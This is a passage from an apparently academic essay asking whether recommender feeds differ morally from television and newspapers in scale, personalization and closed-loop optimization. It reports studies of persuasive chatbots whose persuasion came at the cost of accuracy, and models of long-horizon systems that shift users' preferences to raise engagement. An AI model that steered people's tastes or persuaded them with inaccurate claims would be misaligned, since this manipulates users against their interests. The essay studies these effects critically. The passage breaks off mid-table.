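Seven weeks is long for an experiment and short for a habit. How far the effect would eventually go depends on how much of each week's influence survives into the next:

total effect = weekly effect × (1 + r + r² + …)

Here r is the share of the effect that survives from one week to the next. If half survives, each week must have added about 0.06 standard deviations to reach 0.12 after seven weeks, and the total will never get much above 0.12. If 95% survives, each week needs to have added only 0.02, but the total will be about 0.37 after a year and will level off near 0.40. Both values of r fit the seven-week result equally well, but the eventual total is more than three times as large when r is 95%.

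Short trials could miss television's influence too, but researchers have had years to observe it. A trial of Fox News that ended after the first month might have found nothing, but the channel's effect persisted through 2004 and then grew. Gauthier and colleagues' evidence about followed accounts suggests one way a feed's influence might also build up, but no one has yet tracked people randomly assigned to a ranked feed through several elections.

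Short trials can also overestimate a curator's influence. People may give a feed more attention in their first weeks with it than they will a year later. The paid CNN viewers knew they would be quizzed, so they probably watched more closely than people who leave the news on while they cook.

Trials on scattered individuals also miss participants' influence on other people. If a Fox News viewer talks his neighbor into voting Republican, a comparison of towns will include the neighbor's vote. But if a user in the X experiment persuaded a friend outside it, the experiment didn't measure the friend's change of opinion. If the friend was in the comparison group, the measured effect would shrink.

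Averages can also hide large changes in a few people. If one user in 200 moves by two standard deviations and nobody else moves, the average effect is 0.01 standard deviations, which no experiment of this size would detect. Families who say that Fox News or YouTube transformed a relative are describing this kind of change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that academic experiments can detect only effects above a certain size. DellaVigna and Kaplan had found no effect of Fox News in an earlier draft, so failing to find a small effect doesn't always mean there is none.

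### How far "no larger" holds

Over a few weeks, feeds plausibly change political opinions no more than older media do. X's ranking moved attitudes by about as much as a study of cable news might find, and it didn't change party loyalty. A few slanted video recommendations had a smaller effect. These experiments offer little support for the claim that feeds have far more power over political opinion than television does.

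But "no larger" is a stronger claim than "not shown to be larger". To establish it, a defender would need to show that the upper limit on feeds' effects is below the effects of the older curators. The combined effect on attitudes in the X experiment could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations, and that range doesn't cover what happens after the seventh week. The older evidence also covers years of exposure, so setting it beside a few weeks of a feed is not quite a like-for-like comparison.

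The defender has the least evidence about tastes. No experiment described here established whether a feed gave anyone a lasting liking for a kind of music or food. The closest case is the Chinese video app's celebrity campaign, in which people watched more but showed no sign of a new taste for celebrities. The older studies don't measure such tastes either, so a defender who says that an app could influence Ruth's cooking no more than a newspaper's food column did is guessing about both the app and the column.

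The comparison also depends heavily on which older curator the defender picks. The Fox News effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, but Globo had almost no competition in soap operas, and Chinese pupils couldn't choose another textbook. A recommender might well have less influence than Globo or the textbooks and still have a great deal. Many people would be alarmed to learn that an app could raise its users' trust in officials as much as a government's textbooks did.

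## Whether scale makes a moral difference

Even if a feed changes each user no more than cable news would, one company can do this to a large part of the world's population. Critics often call this the problem of scale. Scale can mean the size of the audience, the hours people spend, the number of selections a curator makes, or the number of people whose selections depend on a single rule. These don't always go together, and the last matters most.

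### Audiences, hours and decisions

Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026) reports that an average of 3.64 billion people a day use Facebook, Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp. Some only send messages, so fewer see a ranked feed. TRT Haber's *Türkiye’de sosyal medya kullanımı haftada 26 saati geçti* reports 5.81 billion social media users worldwide, citing the Digital 2027 Global Overview report. That figure may overstate the number of people, because the report's previous edition, DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, counts "user identities", and one person can have several.

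Some national broadcasters have reached most of their country, though none reaches billions. By 1940, Americans had about one radio for every three people. A Brazilian woman whose idea of a normal family came from Globo's soap operas would have no stronger complaint if the same programs were also popular in India. Showing a program to ten times as many people doesn't change whether it wrongs each viewer, so a program that wrongs its viewers was already wrong with the smaller audience.

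Content may also reach a large audience while making up very little of what those people see. In 2017, Facebook said that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. The University of Pennsylvania's *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online* points out that these posts made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds. That is one post in 25,000, so someone who saw 400 posts a day would see a troll post about once every two months.

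Hours of exposure are a better guide to how much influence a curator could have. People worldwide spend an average of 19 hours and 18 minutes a week on social media and short videos, according to the Turkish newspaper report *Dünya ortalamasını 7 saat aştık! Haftada 26 saat sosyal medyadayız* (2026). In a survey by S&P Global (2025), American adults reported 2.4 hours a day on social media, down from 2.7 in 2023, but the youngest adults reported 5.1, up from 4.5. The Fox News viewers whom Broockman and Kalla paid to watch CNN had been watching Fox for 14 hours a week, so the average person's time on social media is not far above a keen viewer's time with one channel. The youngest American adults reported much more, about 36 hours a week, though they divide that time among several apps.

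Feeds differ most obviously from television in the number of selections. A television channel might choose thirty programs a day and show them to everyone. The Chinese video app that Luo and colleagues studied sends a typical user about 400 videos a day. With 100 million users, an app like that would make 40 billion selections a day, and checking them at one per second would take a person more than 5,000 years of full-time work. The operator therefore has to judge the rule that makes the selections, since nobody could review them all. But a large number of selections doesn't by itself mean a large influence. If each one nudged people in an unrelated direction, most of the nudges would cancel out.

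### One rule instead of a hundred editors

Suppose 100 editors each have an equal share of a country's readers. Each editor's choices shift those readers' liking for cooking by 5 points on a scale of 100, up or down, as if the editor had tossed a coin. If 55 editors happen to push it up and 45 push it down, the national average moves by

(55 × 5 − 45 × 5) / 100 = 0.5 points

That is a typical result. For curators who act independently, the typical size of the shift (its standard deviation) is

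typical shift = 5 × √(sum of the squared audience shares)

With 100 equal editors, each share is 0.01, the squared shares add up to 0.01, and the average typically shifts by 0.5 points. If one rule selects for everyone and pushes everyone the same way, its share is 1 and the average shifts by the full 5 points.

Each reader's interest in cooking shifts by 5 points in both cases, so no reader could tell from her own experience whether her country had 100 editors or one rule. With 100 editors, about half the readers become keener on cooking and half less keen, whereas one rule moves everyone in the same direction. This is a numerical version of Hayek's point that the influences of many producers partly offset one another.

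The example understates the old editors' combined influence, because they were never independent. They often had similar backgrounds and took stories from the same news agencies. If any two of them pushed in the same direction 62.5% of the time instead of 50%, the typical shift would rise from 0.5 points to about 2.5. Three independent television networks of equal size would typically produce a shift of 2.9 points, and a broadcaster with a monopoly would produce the full 5. Concentration therefore distinguishes feeds much more clearly from a varied local press than from national television.

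It may also exaggerate what a single rule does. The same rule can give Ruth cooking and her neighbor football. If it moved 60% of people up by 5 points and 40% down by 5, the average would move by only 1 point. Real rankings do affect groups differently. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) describes one case in its headline. The full 5 points is therefore an upper limit on the average shift, although systems that learn from users' reactions may also make people's choices more alike.

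Whoever sets a single rule for many people has an unusual kind of control, even when the rule pushes those people in different directions. In the example of the onion lesson and the kitchen prank, removing one deduction for clickbait put the prank first. An operator could make that change for every user in an afternoon, while someone who wanted 100 editors to run more pranks would have to persuade them one at a time.

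### Influence too small to wrong anyone

A defender could say that none of this matters if nobody has a complaint. Each reader in the example is affected as much under one system as under the other, so it is hard to see whom the single rule wrongs. Benn and Lazar (2021) answer this in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* by distinguishing two kinds of objection.

An interactional objection is about what one party does to another, such as lying. The person lied to has a claim against such treatment whether or not anyone else supports her. A structural objection is about the combined effects of many interactions, including who ends up with power and what a society knows. Nobody has a personal claim to a particular distribution of power, so Benn and Lazar think people have to decide together which distribution they want.

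They apply the distinction to manipulation. On their account, someone manipulates a person if, to change what she does, he undermines her ability to choose what serves her goals, for instance by exploiting her moods or mental shortcuts. He need not hide this, since many weaknesses can be exploited even in people who know about them. Manipulation wrongs her by overriding her will and by treating her as an inferior. It is more serious if it is more likely to succeed, and if it leaves her with a much worse option than she would otherwise have chosen.

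By that standard, most online advertising is a minor wrong at worst. It rarely changes what a particular person does, and when it does, it often changes only which product she buys. Benn and Lazar also deny that technology companies' dominance of advertising proves that targeting works, because advertisers would need to be wherever people spend their time even if it didn't. But they think people are seriously wronged when what a feed showed them has changed their whole view of the world.

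A small chance of changing each person's choice can make it almost certain that a group's choice changes, which Benn and Lazar call stochastic manipulation. Suppose a ranking gives each of ten million supporters of one party a 1 in 200 chance of switching to its rival. About 50,000 switch. Each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other, so a lead of 80,000 votes becomes a deficit of 20,000. The ranking has decided the election, even though almost everyone voted as they would have without it.

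Benn and Lazar argue that even the people who switched have a weaker complaint than the victims of a more reliable method. In a hypothetical case, Alan manipulates Beth by a method that almost always works. He also tries an unreliable method on 25 other people, and it works only on Carl. If Carl's complaint were as serious as Beth's, the other 24 would have complaints nearly as serious, because a failed attempt to wrong someone isn't much better than a successful one. It is implausible that all 24 have complaints nearly as serious as Beth's, so Carl's must be less serious than hers.

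This argument is about how much disrespect Alan shows each person, and Benn and Lazar accept that Carl loses as much control over his choice as Beth does. The argument also applies better to Alan than to an operator. Alan might reasonably expect to fail with everyone, but an operator who tries the unreliable method on ten million people knows it will work on thousands of them. As with the casino designers in Ivanković and Moles's paper, not knowing which people will be affected is a poor excuse. Benn and Lazar may therefore underrate the individual complaints, but their structural objection doesn't depend on those complaints being serious.

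Part of that objection is that a few people can influence so many others, which is troubling even if they rarely do. People would object to one man owning every newspaper in the country even if he never interfered with what they printed. Another part is about trust. Benn and Lazar imagine a country where something in the water may be turning people into robots that an enemy can reprogram, and only one private company can test the water. Citizens would find it hard to debate in good faith even if very few of them were robots, and the company would wrong them by keeping its results secret. Operators are in a similar position, because they can test how their rankings affect people and outsiders mostly can't.

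Structural effects can be bad even when each transaction is good for the person involved. Benn and Lazar give the example of the Prime badge that Amazon puts on some products. The badge may help each shopper find a good deal, while the purchases together drive Amazon's competitors out of business.

How worried people should be still depends on how much a ranking can influence them. Benn and Lazar wrote that automated influence had "surely" played a significant role in the political upheaval of the previous five years. Later experiments don't justify that confidence, since X's ranking changed opinions about current events but not party loyalty. If no available ranking could change anyone's opinions, there would be no power to object to. But the experiments mostly tested rankings that companies actually used, not rankings that someone might design to change opinions.

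A structural objection is hard to answer with the argument from precedent. Someone can accept that shaping people's preferences does not in itself wrong them, whether an editor or a feed does it, and still think that nobody should be able to shift the preferences of an entire population at once.

### What producers learn from a ranking

A ranking can also affect people who never use it. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that research on feeds focuses too much on the person viewing them. Ranking gives some messages a larger audience, and people who post notice what does well and make more of it, which gradually changes the supply available to everyone.

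Suppose pranks make up 20% of cooking videos before an app starts ranking them. Ranking then brings pranks more viewers, so cooks make more of them, and two years later half of all new cooking videos are pranks. The ranked feed is now 60% pranks, and a newest-first feed is 50% pranks because it draws on the same videos. An experiment comparing the two feeds would find a difference of 10 percentage points, although ranking had raised the share of pranks by 40 points in the ranked feed and 30 points in the newest-first feed. This may partly explain why, as Clementson argues, mixed findings about short-term persuasion are compatible with serious risks to the supply of information.

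Munger, who writes the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, goes further and says his model of supply and demand on social media suggests that feedback from audiences to producers is "by far the largest effect". This gives the defender some support. If cooks make pranks because viewers love them, the viewers are shaping the supply at least as much as the software is.

Ratings and circulation figures also influenced what producers and editors chose to make. When a network canceled an unpopular drama, other producers learned what not to make, and newspaper editors could see which front pages sold. If changing what producers make were enough to condemn a curator, we would have to condemn most commercial television too.

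Television ratings, however, went to a fairly small group of professionals and usually described a whole program, while view counts go to anyone who posts, for every video, often within minutes. Producers can therefore adjust much faster, but it's harder for them to tell whose tastes they are adjusting to. If an onion lesson gets 200 views, viewers may have been bored by it, or the software may have hardly shown it to anyone. Television had a similar problem because a good program could fail in a bad time slot, but its producers knew which slot they had.

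Concentration matters too. Newspapers in two towns learned from different readers, so one might find that its readers wanted recipes and the other that its readers wanted crime stories. But cooks on the same app all adapt to the same weights. If those weights favor pranks, thousands of cooks can move towards pranks together, and Ruth will find fewer onion lessons even if she looks for them.

### Whether users can leave

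The defender's best reply is that nobody has to use a particular feed. An American who disliked one television network in 1965 had two others to try. A viewer today can delete an app, install a different one, or choose from more films and videos than she could watch in a lifetime. The typical social media user visits 6.75 platforms a month, according to AAP's *Digital 2026*, and streaming now accounts for 50.4% of television viewing time.

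The reply is strong against anyone who thinks feeds ended a golden age of variety. If people divided their time equally among seven feeds that pushed in independent directions, the typical shift would be 1.9 points by the formula above, which the defender can fairly call an improvement on the 2.9 for three networks.

People don't divide their time equally, though. An app someone opens twice a month counts towards the 6.75 as much as one they use every evening. The typical TikTok user on Android spends 1 hour and 37 minutes a day in the app, according to PPC Land's *Social media reaches 68.7% of global population*, far more than users spend on any other social platform. If everyone spent 80% of their time on the same app and split the rest among six others, the typical shift would be about 4 points.

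The feeds aren't independent either. Facebook and Instagram have the same owner, and rival companies mostly predict the same kinds of reaction. Seven apps that all rank for watch time may push their users in much the same direction, just as seven newspapers with one owner might. The move from broadcasting to streaming doesn't necessarily reduce the role of ranking, because services such as Netflix also rank what they offer. Having a huge stock of videos doesn't solve this problem, because only another way of selecting from that stock would offset the ranking.

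More competition could even make things worse. Benn and Lazar think technology companies could carry out some reforms effectively only if they stay large enough to prevent a race to the bottom. An operator that stopped showing Ruth videos at midnight might lose her to one that kept showing them. Benn and Lazar are no happier with giving governments the same access to people's digital lives, and they describe the situation as an impasse.

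Leaving an app is also harder than changing channels was. A viewer who switched networks lost only the program she was watching. If Ruth leaves an app, she has to start over with the next one and may lose touch with friends. Benn and Lazar point out that agreeing to something means little without a reasonable alternative. Sharing less data may not be one, because a company can build its predictions from the data of as little as a fifth of a population and apply them to everyone else, using details that people can't avoid giving when they use the service.

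Even if Ruth could leave the app without losing anything, that would answer only some of the objections. Leaving would protect her from being manipulated by the app, but it wouldn't bring back the onion lessons that cooks have stopped making, and she would still live under a government chosen partly by people who had stayed. Her departure would also barely reduce the operator's power over everyone else. Many users would have to leave at about the same time to do that, and each has a reason to wait for the others.

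The comparison with three networks has another drawback for the defender. Until 1987, the fairness doctrine applied to American broadcasters but not to newspapers. So the government did treat the older curators most like feeds in scale as a special concern. The defender can reply that a shortage of broadcast frequencies justified the doctrine, and that no such shortage prevents anyone from launching an app. But people have less reason to join an app their friends don't use, and that can keep a rival small even without a shortage.

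## Whether personalization makes a moral difference

A broadcaster with a monopoly could reach a whole country but had to show everyone the same program, whereas a feed can reach as many people and show each of them something different. Critics say that this makes the feed's influence stronger, hides it from everyone else, and lets the operator exploit what it knows about each person's weaknesses. But a good tutor also tailors her teaching to each student, and hardly anyone objects to that.

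### Different items and different wordings

Personalization can mean choosing different items for different people, or wording the same message differently for each. If an app shows Ruth bread videos and her neighbor football, it is personalizing the selection. If a company sells them the same oven, but tells Ruth that it bakes evenly and her neighbor that it can heat a pizza during halftime, it is personalizing the wording. Librarians mostly personalize the selection, while salesmen in shops routinely personalize the wording.

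Feeds mostly personalize which posts people see, not the posts themselves, so everyone who gets the bread video gets the same one. In advertising, the wording has begun to vary too. Meta's *Implementing generative AI API features for ads creative* (2024) describes a tool that turns an advertiser's text into several versions. Rijo's *Explaining Advantage+* (2026) reports that Advantage+, Meta's automated advertising system, then decides who sees which version. PYMNTS's *Meta to Use GenAI to Automate Ad Creation and Targeting* reported a plan to vary an advertisement in real time by factors such as the viewer's location. Chatbots can go further and write every answer for one person.

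Wording can be tailored in several ways. El-Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues used language models to write advertisements for four demographic groups and ran them on Meta's platforms. They tried changing the tone, adding themes a group might care about, and stressing different parts of the original text.

### Whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive

Most of the recent trials have tested personalized wording, and the largest found that tailoring added little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, in which chatbots argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Some chatbots received the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it. With other chatbots, the researchers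 also used facts such as age, gender and party to train the chatbot or to pick its most promising replies.

Tailoring messages to the person added 0.43 points on average, and no tailoring method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Telling a chatbot to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as it could, about five times the average gain from tailoring. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate, so the facts weren't always true.

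The gains from personalization were also small when the outcome was a donation rather than a survey answer. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave Americans a ten-cent bonus and showed each of them six short appeals for cancer charities. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different person. In the first experiment, with 658 people, donations were not significantly larger for appeals tailored to the reader than for generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, the average appeal tailored to the reader received 13.7% of the bonus and the average generic one 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent.

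In the second experiment, readers rated a language model's appeals at 4.55 out of 7 for persuasiveness when the appeals were badly fitted to them, compared with 4.94 for generic appeals and 4.93 for well-fitted ones. Feeds' predictions about any one person are weak, so an operator that misjudges Ruth might persuade her more effectively with the message it gives everyone.

Other trials disagree about the size of the gain:

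- Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).
- *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a trial in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the other person.
- Argyle and colleagues found only modest gains over a well-crafted generic message, as *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports.
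- In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an assistant argued against expert recommendations in a fictional scenario, and the 407 participants found it most persuasive when it was neutral and untailored.

An influence that grows with familiarity might not show up in a single conversation. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long survey about the person, and a third group's had neither. People came to feel closer to all three chatbots at about the same rate. At the end of the first day, both groups with personalized chatbots were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the third group. The chatbot with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, only instructions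 to personalize, so its manner may have put people off.

One result in that study suggests the opposite. At the end, people whose chatbot had a memory accepted more of its plausible suggestions in a separate task, but no more of its impossible ones. Akbulut and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, and they tested enough outcomes that it could be due to chance.

These trials are good evidence against the idea that knowing a few facts about a person makes her easy to persuade, and they fit Benn and Lazar's doubts about targeted advertising. They provide much less evidence about the effects of choosing what each person sees, which is the main way feeds personalize. A feed that showed everyone the same popular videos would show football to people who hate it, and many of them would close the app. Suppose such a feed would get Ruth to watch 10 cooking videos a month, while a personalized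 one would get her to watch 60. Even if each video affects her equally either way, the personalized feed has six times as many chances to change her.

### What readers of one newspaper could criticize

Readers of a printed newspaper know that everyone else who bought it saw the same advertisements. In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that advertising rules have depended on this shared context, because the people who complain about a harmful advertisement are usually not the ones it harms. For example, a financial adviser might recognize a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher might notice that a clothing advertisement plays on teenagers' worries about their bodies. When advertisements are targeted online, the adviser and the teacher may never see them. Milano and colleagues call this loss of shared context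 epistemic fragmentation.

Suppose one reader in a thousand would recognize the tax scheme as a fraud and report it. A newspaper with 100,000 readers has about 100 such people. If the advertiser instead uses software to pick 1,000 people who are in debt and easily confused by tax forms, the audience may include no one who would report it. The advertiser then escapes criticism without making the message more persuasive, so the small gains in persuasion in the trials don't answer this complaint.

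This is different from a filter bubble, in which a person sees only views like her own. Ruth could see a wide range of advertisements and still not know what her neighbor sees. Milano and colleagues also imagine a sexist car advertisement that reaches only people who agree with the stereotype. Nobody would complain about it, because the people who might object would never see it.

A defender can answer that most posts in a feed are public. If Ruth sees a dangerous diet video, she can send it to a doctor, who can criticize it in front of a larger audience than any letter to the editor had. This answer works for single items, because personalized selection doesn't change them, but it doesn't work for sequences. The doctor can watch the video but can't see that a 14-year-old got forty like it in a week, and the sequence may be what harms her. If the wording also varies by user, the answer fails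 even for single items, since the doctor and the girl may have read different messages.

The defender can also point out that door-to-door salesmen talked to people one at a time and in private. But Americans found this remarkable enough to regulate, and since the 1970s a federal rule has given buyers three days to cancel many purchases made at home.

People can partly restore a shared body of content that everyone can examine. Milano, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2021) describe broadcasters who asked their audiences to send in the targeted advertisements from their feeds so that others could examine them. Milano and colleagues also suggest requiring advertisers to target only broad groups, limiting the share of advertisements they can target, or banning targeting altogether. They admit that a ban would achieve little if the posts around the advertisements still differed from person to person.

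### Measuring what an audience has in common

The commonality measure that Ferraro and colleagues developed for films, music and books puts a number on part of what a mass audience shared. For each user, they estimate familiarity with a category, such as West African film, as the share of its items that the user is likely to reach in a ranked list. Then they multiply across users:

commonality = familiarity of user 1 × familiarity of user 2 × … × familiarity of the last user

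Suppose the category has ten films and the audience is Ruth and her neighbor. If each sees five of the films, commonality is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If Ruth sees all ten and her neighbor sees none, average familiarity is still 0.5, but commonality is 1 × 0 = 0, because Ruth's familiarity with the category can't make up for her neighbor's lack of it.

However, the measure doesn't require anyone to see the same film. Ruth and her neighbor would still score 0.25 if each saw five films the other didn't, leaving them no shared film to argue about. In the 2022 study, listing films at random gave much higher commonality than the algorithm that best fitted individual users, although random lists are a poor way to start a conversation. The measure suits Milano and colleagues' teacher less well than it suits a broadcaster that wants everyone to know something of a culture.

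Better personalization doesn't always reduce commonality, either. Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, using a more stable way of combining categories. For films, the correlation between fitting individual users and commonality was −0.21, weaker than the −0.45 they had found before. It was 0.07 for books and +0.45 for music, where the algorithms that fitted listeners better tended to give them more in common. For films, mixing chosen items into personalized lists also raised commonality, and the fit to individual users got worse only gradually. An operator could therefore restore some common ground without giving up personalization.

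### What an operator knows about weak points

The UK government's *Landscape Summary Online Targeting* quotes the law professor Paul Schwartz: "The more that is known about someone, the easier [they are] to control." In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Yeung raised a version of this worry about what she called the hypernudge. An ordinary nudge is fixed and the same for every customer, but in a hypernudge, software fits the options to one person and keeps adjusting them as it collects more data. If Carolyn could hypernudge, she would know that Jeff takes cake after a bad night's sleep, and she would move the cake forward as he came in.

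Yeung doubts that asking for people's consent solves the problem, since they can't foresee how an operator will use what it learns. The trials of tailored messages are weak evidence against her worry, because they mostly gave chatbots people's opinions and demographic details, not their weaknesses, and they reported average effects. An ordinary casino advertisement can tempt someone who is trying to quit gambling if it arrives at midnight on payday.

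Milano and colleagues call this an exploitative context, where the harm comes from who gets the message rather than from its content. Advertisements for fatty food may be acceptable in general but not when companies aim them at children. They add that targeting people with an inferred interest in gambling may be wrong even if those people like the advertisements, and that people who like them rarely complain. Nobody at the company has to intend this, because software that predicts clicks will send casino advertisements to compulsive gamblers if they click on them, even without a record identifying them as gamblers.

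Hidden targeting can also make it harder for people to understand their weaknesses. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* argues that profiling can keep people from making sense of important parts of their experience, partly because it separates each person's experience from everyone else's. A man who sees casino advertisements every night may assume that everyone does and conclude that he is unusually weak. If he could see that his brother's feed had none, he might blame the advertisements instead.

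### The good tutor

Suppose Ruth hires Ana to teach her to bake. Ana knows that Ruth gives up when a loaf fails in front of other people, so she teaches her alone and starts with a flatbread that rarely goes wrong. Ana probably influences Ruth more than a television cook would, nobody else sees the lessons, and they rely on knowing one of Ruth's weak points. If the three complaints were enough to condemn an influence, Ana's would be worse than the television cook's, yet most people would recommend her as a teacher.

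The defender can fairly conclude that personalization isn't wrong in itself. The critic then has to say how Ana differs from a feed.

One difference is whose ends Ana serves. She wants Ruth to be able to bake without her. She also wants to be paid, and a tutor who charges by the hour has some reason to make the lessons last, so a commercial motive can't be the whole difference. But if Ana used Ruth's fear of failure to sell her ten lessons she didn't need, Ruth would have a complaint, even though Ana's knowledge and skill would be the same. An operator that uses Ruth's bedtime habit to keep her watching until two in the morning treats her the same way. If it used the habit to help her stop at eleven, as she had asked, it would be more like Ana teaching Ruth to bake on her own.

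A good purpose isn't enough, though. If Ana had learned about the fear by reading Ruth's diary, the lessons would be just as useful, but Ruth would still be angry. It matters that Ruth knows roughly what the other person knows about her, even if she knows much less about them. A librarian may remember everything she has borrowed for ten years, but she knows roughly what he knows, because she told him or he stamped the books, and she can usually tell how he is using it. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction for chatbots. People take a conscious part in the tailoring when they state their preferences, but may not when the software infers them. Feeds rely mostly on inference, so Ruth doesn't know what her viewing has revealed about her.

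The more an influence depends on a judgment about one person, the more reason that person has to want a chance to dispute the judgment. If Ana thinks Ruth is afraid of yeast, Ruth can say that she finds it boring, and Ana has to change the lesson or give a reason for keeping it. On the app, Ruth can skip a video or use whatever controls are offered, and the next prediction may improve, but nobody has to tell her why the app predicted that she would want the video. She can't question a cookbook's author either, but she doesn't mind, because the author never claimed to know her.

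A human can fail all three tests. A friend who earns a secret commission on the pans he recommends fails at least two, however well he knows Ruth. Software could also pass them. Kirk and colleagues mention AI tutors with knowledge of what a learner understands and wants to achieve. Such a tutor could show Ruth its notes, explain its choice of exercise and let her correct it. So the tests don't depend on whether a person or a program does the tailoring, and it would be fair to defend a feed that passed them by comparing it to Ana.

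### Whether following tastes means changing them less

The defender can also reply that personalization counts in the feed's favor. Mass media gave everyone the same mix, so most people got things they hadn't wanted, and some came to like them. A feed follows the tastes people already have, so it may change those tastes less.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a person's tastes move a tenth of the way toward whatever mix she watches:

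shift = 0.1 × (share shown − share wanted)

If a woman wants 20% of what she watches to be sport and her only channel shows 50%, her preference rises by 3 points, to 23%. A feed that shows her exactly 20% doesn't change her preference. The celebrity campaign on the Chinese video app is consistent with this, since people watched more but showed no sign of a new taste.

The model assumes that the feed follows what Ruth wants, but feeds mostly follow what people react to. If she lingers on fights between players and the feed raises sport to 40%, she moves by 2 points, not much less than with the channel. The model also assumes that getting what she already likes leaves her liking it just as much. That may be false, because an hour of cooking videos every night could turn her mild interest into a passion without showing her anything she didn't want.

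The reply also depends on the baseline. Suppose that without the feed, Ruth would have grown tired of cooking by June and taken up the cello. If the feed kept her as interested in cooking as she was in January, a comparison with her earlier tastes would show no shift, even though the feed had changed what she came to care about. Whether the feed has this effect depends partly on how the system responds as she begins to lose interest.

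## Systems that learn from the reactions they cause

Suppose Ruth starts skipping bread videos in May. The app could show her cello videos instead, or whichever cooking videos have held the attention of other people who were losing interest. Its choice depends on its record of earlier reactions, many of which its own selections caused.

Closed-loop optimization means automatically and repeatedly adjusting a selection rule based on reactions to its own selections. Of all the features of feeds, it is the strongest candidate for a difference in kind from older forms of curation. Monopoly broadcasters had huge audiences and tutors gave personal lessons, but it is hard to think of an older curator whose choices changed automatically with each person's responses.

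### One turn of the loop

The app shows some items, records what the user does, updates its predictions, and uses them to choose what to show next. Suppose it estimates a 4% chance that Ruth will play a bread video. It shows her ten, and she plays three. The next update raises the estimate to 10%, so bread videos outrank football videos more often, and she gets thirty bread videos the following week.

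A low estimate can also stay low because the app acts on it. If the app puts her chance of playing a cello video at 0.5%, it will hardly ever show her one, so she will have few chances to prove the estimate wrong. Luo and colleagues describe such feedback as self-censoring. They add that if updating the selection rule is costly, weak evidence may never trigger an update, leaving the wrong estimate in place.

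They think the sleep-reminder campaign on the Chinese video app supplied the missing evidence. The campaign changed very little directly, since only about 18% of users in the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. Yet the two groups' feeds differed over the eight weeks after the boost ended. The share of gaming videos was 3.9% larger in the boosted group's feeds than in the other group's, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% smaller. The share of celebrity videos, the kind the campaign had promoted, was only 0.6% larger.

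The company set out to get people to bed, but its software used their reactions to build a feed that kept them up. Luo and colleagues call this an "algorithmic nudge reversal". It is good evidence that a feedback loop can defeat its operator's purpose, but much weaker evidence that a loop changes tastes, since the app probably just served existing ones better. Live-stream viewing, which the ranking didn't control, stayed the same, and that counts somewhat against the idea that people had grown fonder of the app.

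### The next click or all of them

A myopic system maximizes the next reaction. A long-horizon system maximizes the total over many future reactions, and the user's preferences can change along the way:

total = E[ Σ γᵗ × (uₜ · xₜ) ]

uₜ₊₁ = f(uₜ, sₜ)

Here t counts the rounds. As in the earlier formula for value, uₜ stands for the user's preferences, xₜ for the item she picks and uₜ · xₜ for its value to her, which is also her engagement in the model. The system shows her the selection sₜ. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rounds count for less. Σ sums over the rounds, and E averages over everything that depends on chance. The function f gives her preferences in the next round, which depend partly on what she has just seen.

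A myopic system takes the user's current preferences, uₜ, as given and selects items that fit them. A long-horizon system can also increase total engagement by showing items that shift her preferences toward ones that are easier to engage.

Suppose an app shows a user one of two kinds of content, A or B, in each of ten rounds. Whenever it shows her A, the chance that she clicks is 0.5. If it keeps showing her B, the chance is 0.3 for the first three rounds, but this exposure shifts her taste, and from the fourth round on the chance is 0.8.

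A: 10 × 0.5 = 5 clicks

B: (3 × 0.3) + (7 × 0.8) = 6.5 clicks

A myopic system compares 0.5 with 0.3 and shows A. Her taste stays the same, so the system makes the same choice every time, for an expected total of 5 clicks. A long-horizon system that has learned from other users how seeing B changes their taste shows B, for an expected total of 6.5.

The result depends on how far ahead the system looks. Over five rounds, A and B tie at 2.5 clicks. Over ten rounds with a discount factor of 0.7, A's discounted total is higher, at 1.62 to B's 1.50, because most of B's clicks come late.

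The total of 6.5 counts only clicks, so it would be the same whether B was Jane Austen's novels or videos of slot machines. If B is Austen, a defender can point out that pupils often need three dull weeks with a novel before they enjoy it, and that a teacher who cared only about the next lesson would never assign one. In that respect, the long-horizon system is more like Hayek's literature teachers than the myopic system is.

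### A simulation with a known incentive

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a system that maximizes such a total would steer people's tastes. They represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. In each round, the system chose one of six mixes of content, and users picked items that suited them, with some randomness. Their tastes then moved partly toward ones that would suit the content they expected to see next.

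Carroll and colleagues valued the items users picked according to three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed with a random feed.

| Preferences used to value the items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
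| Those after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

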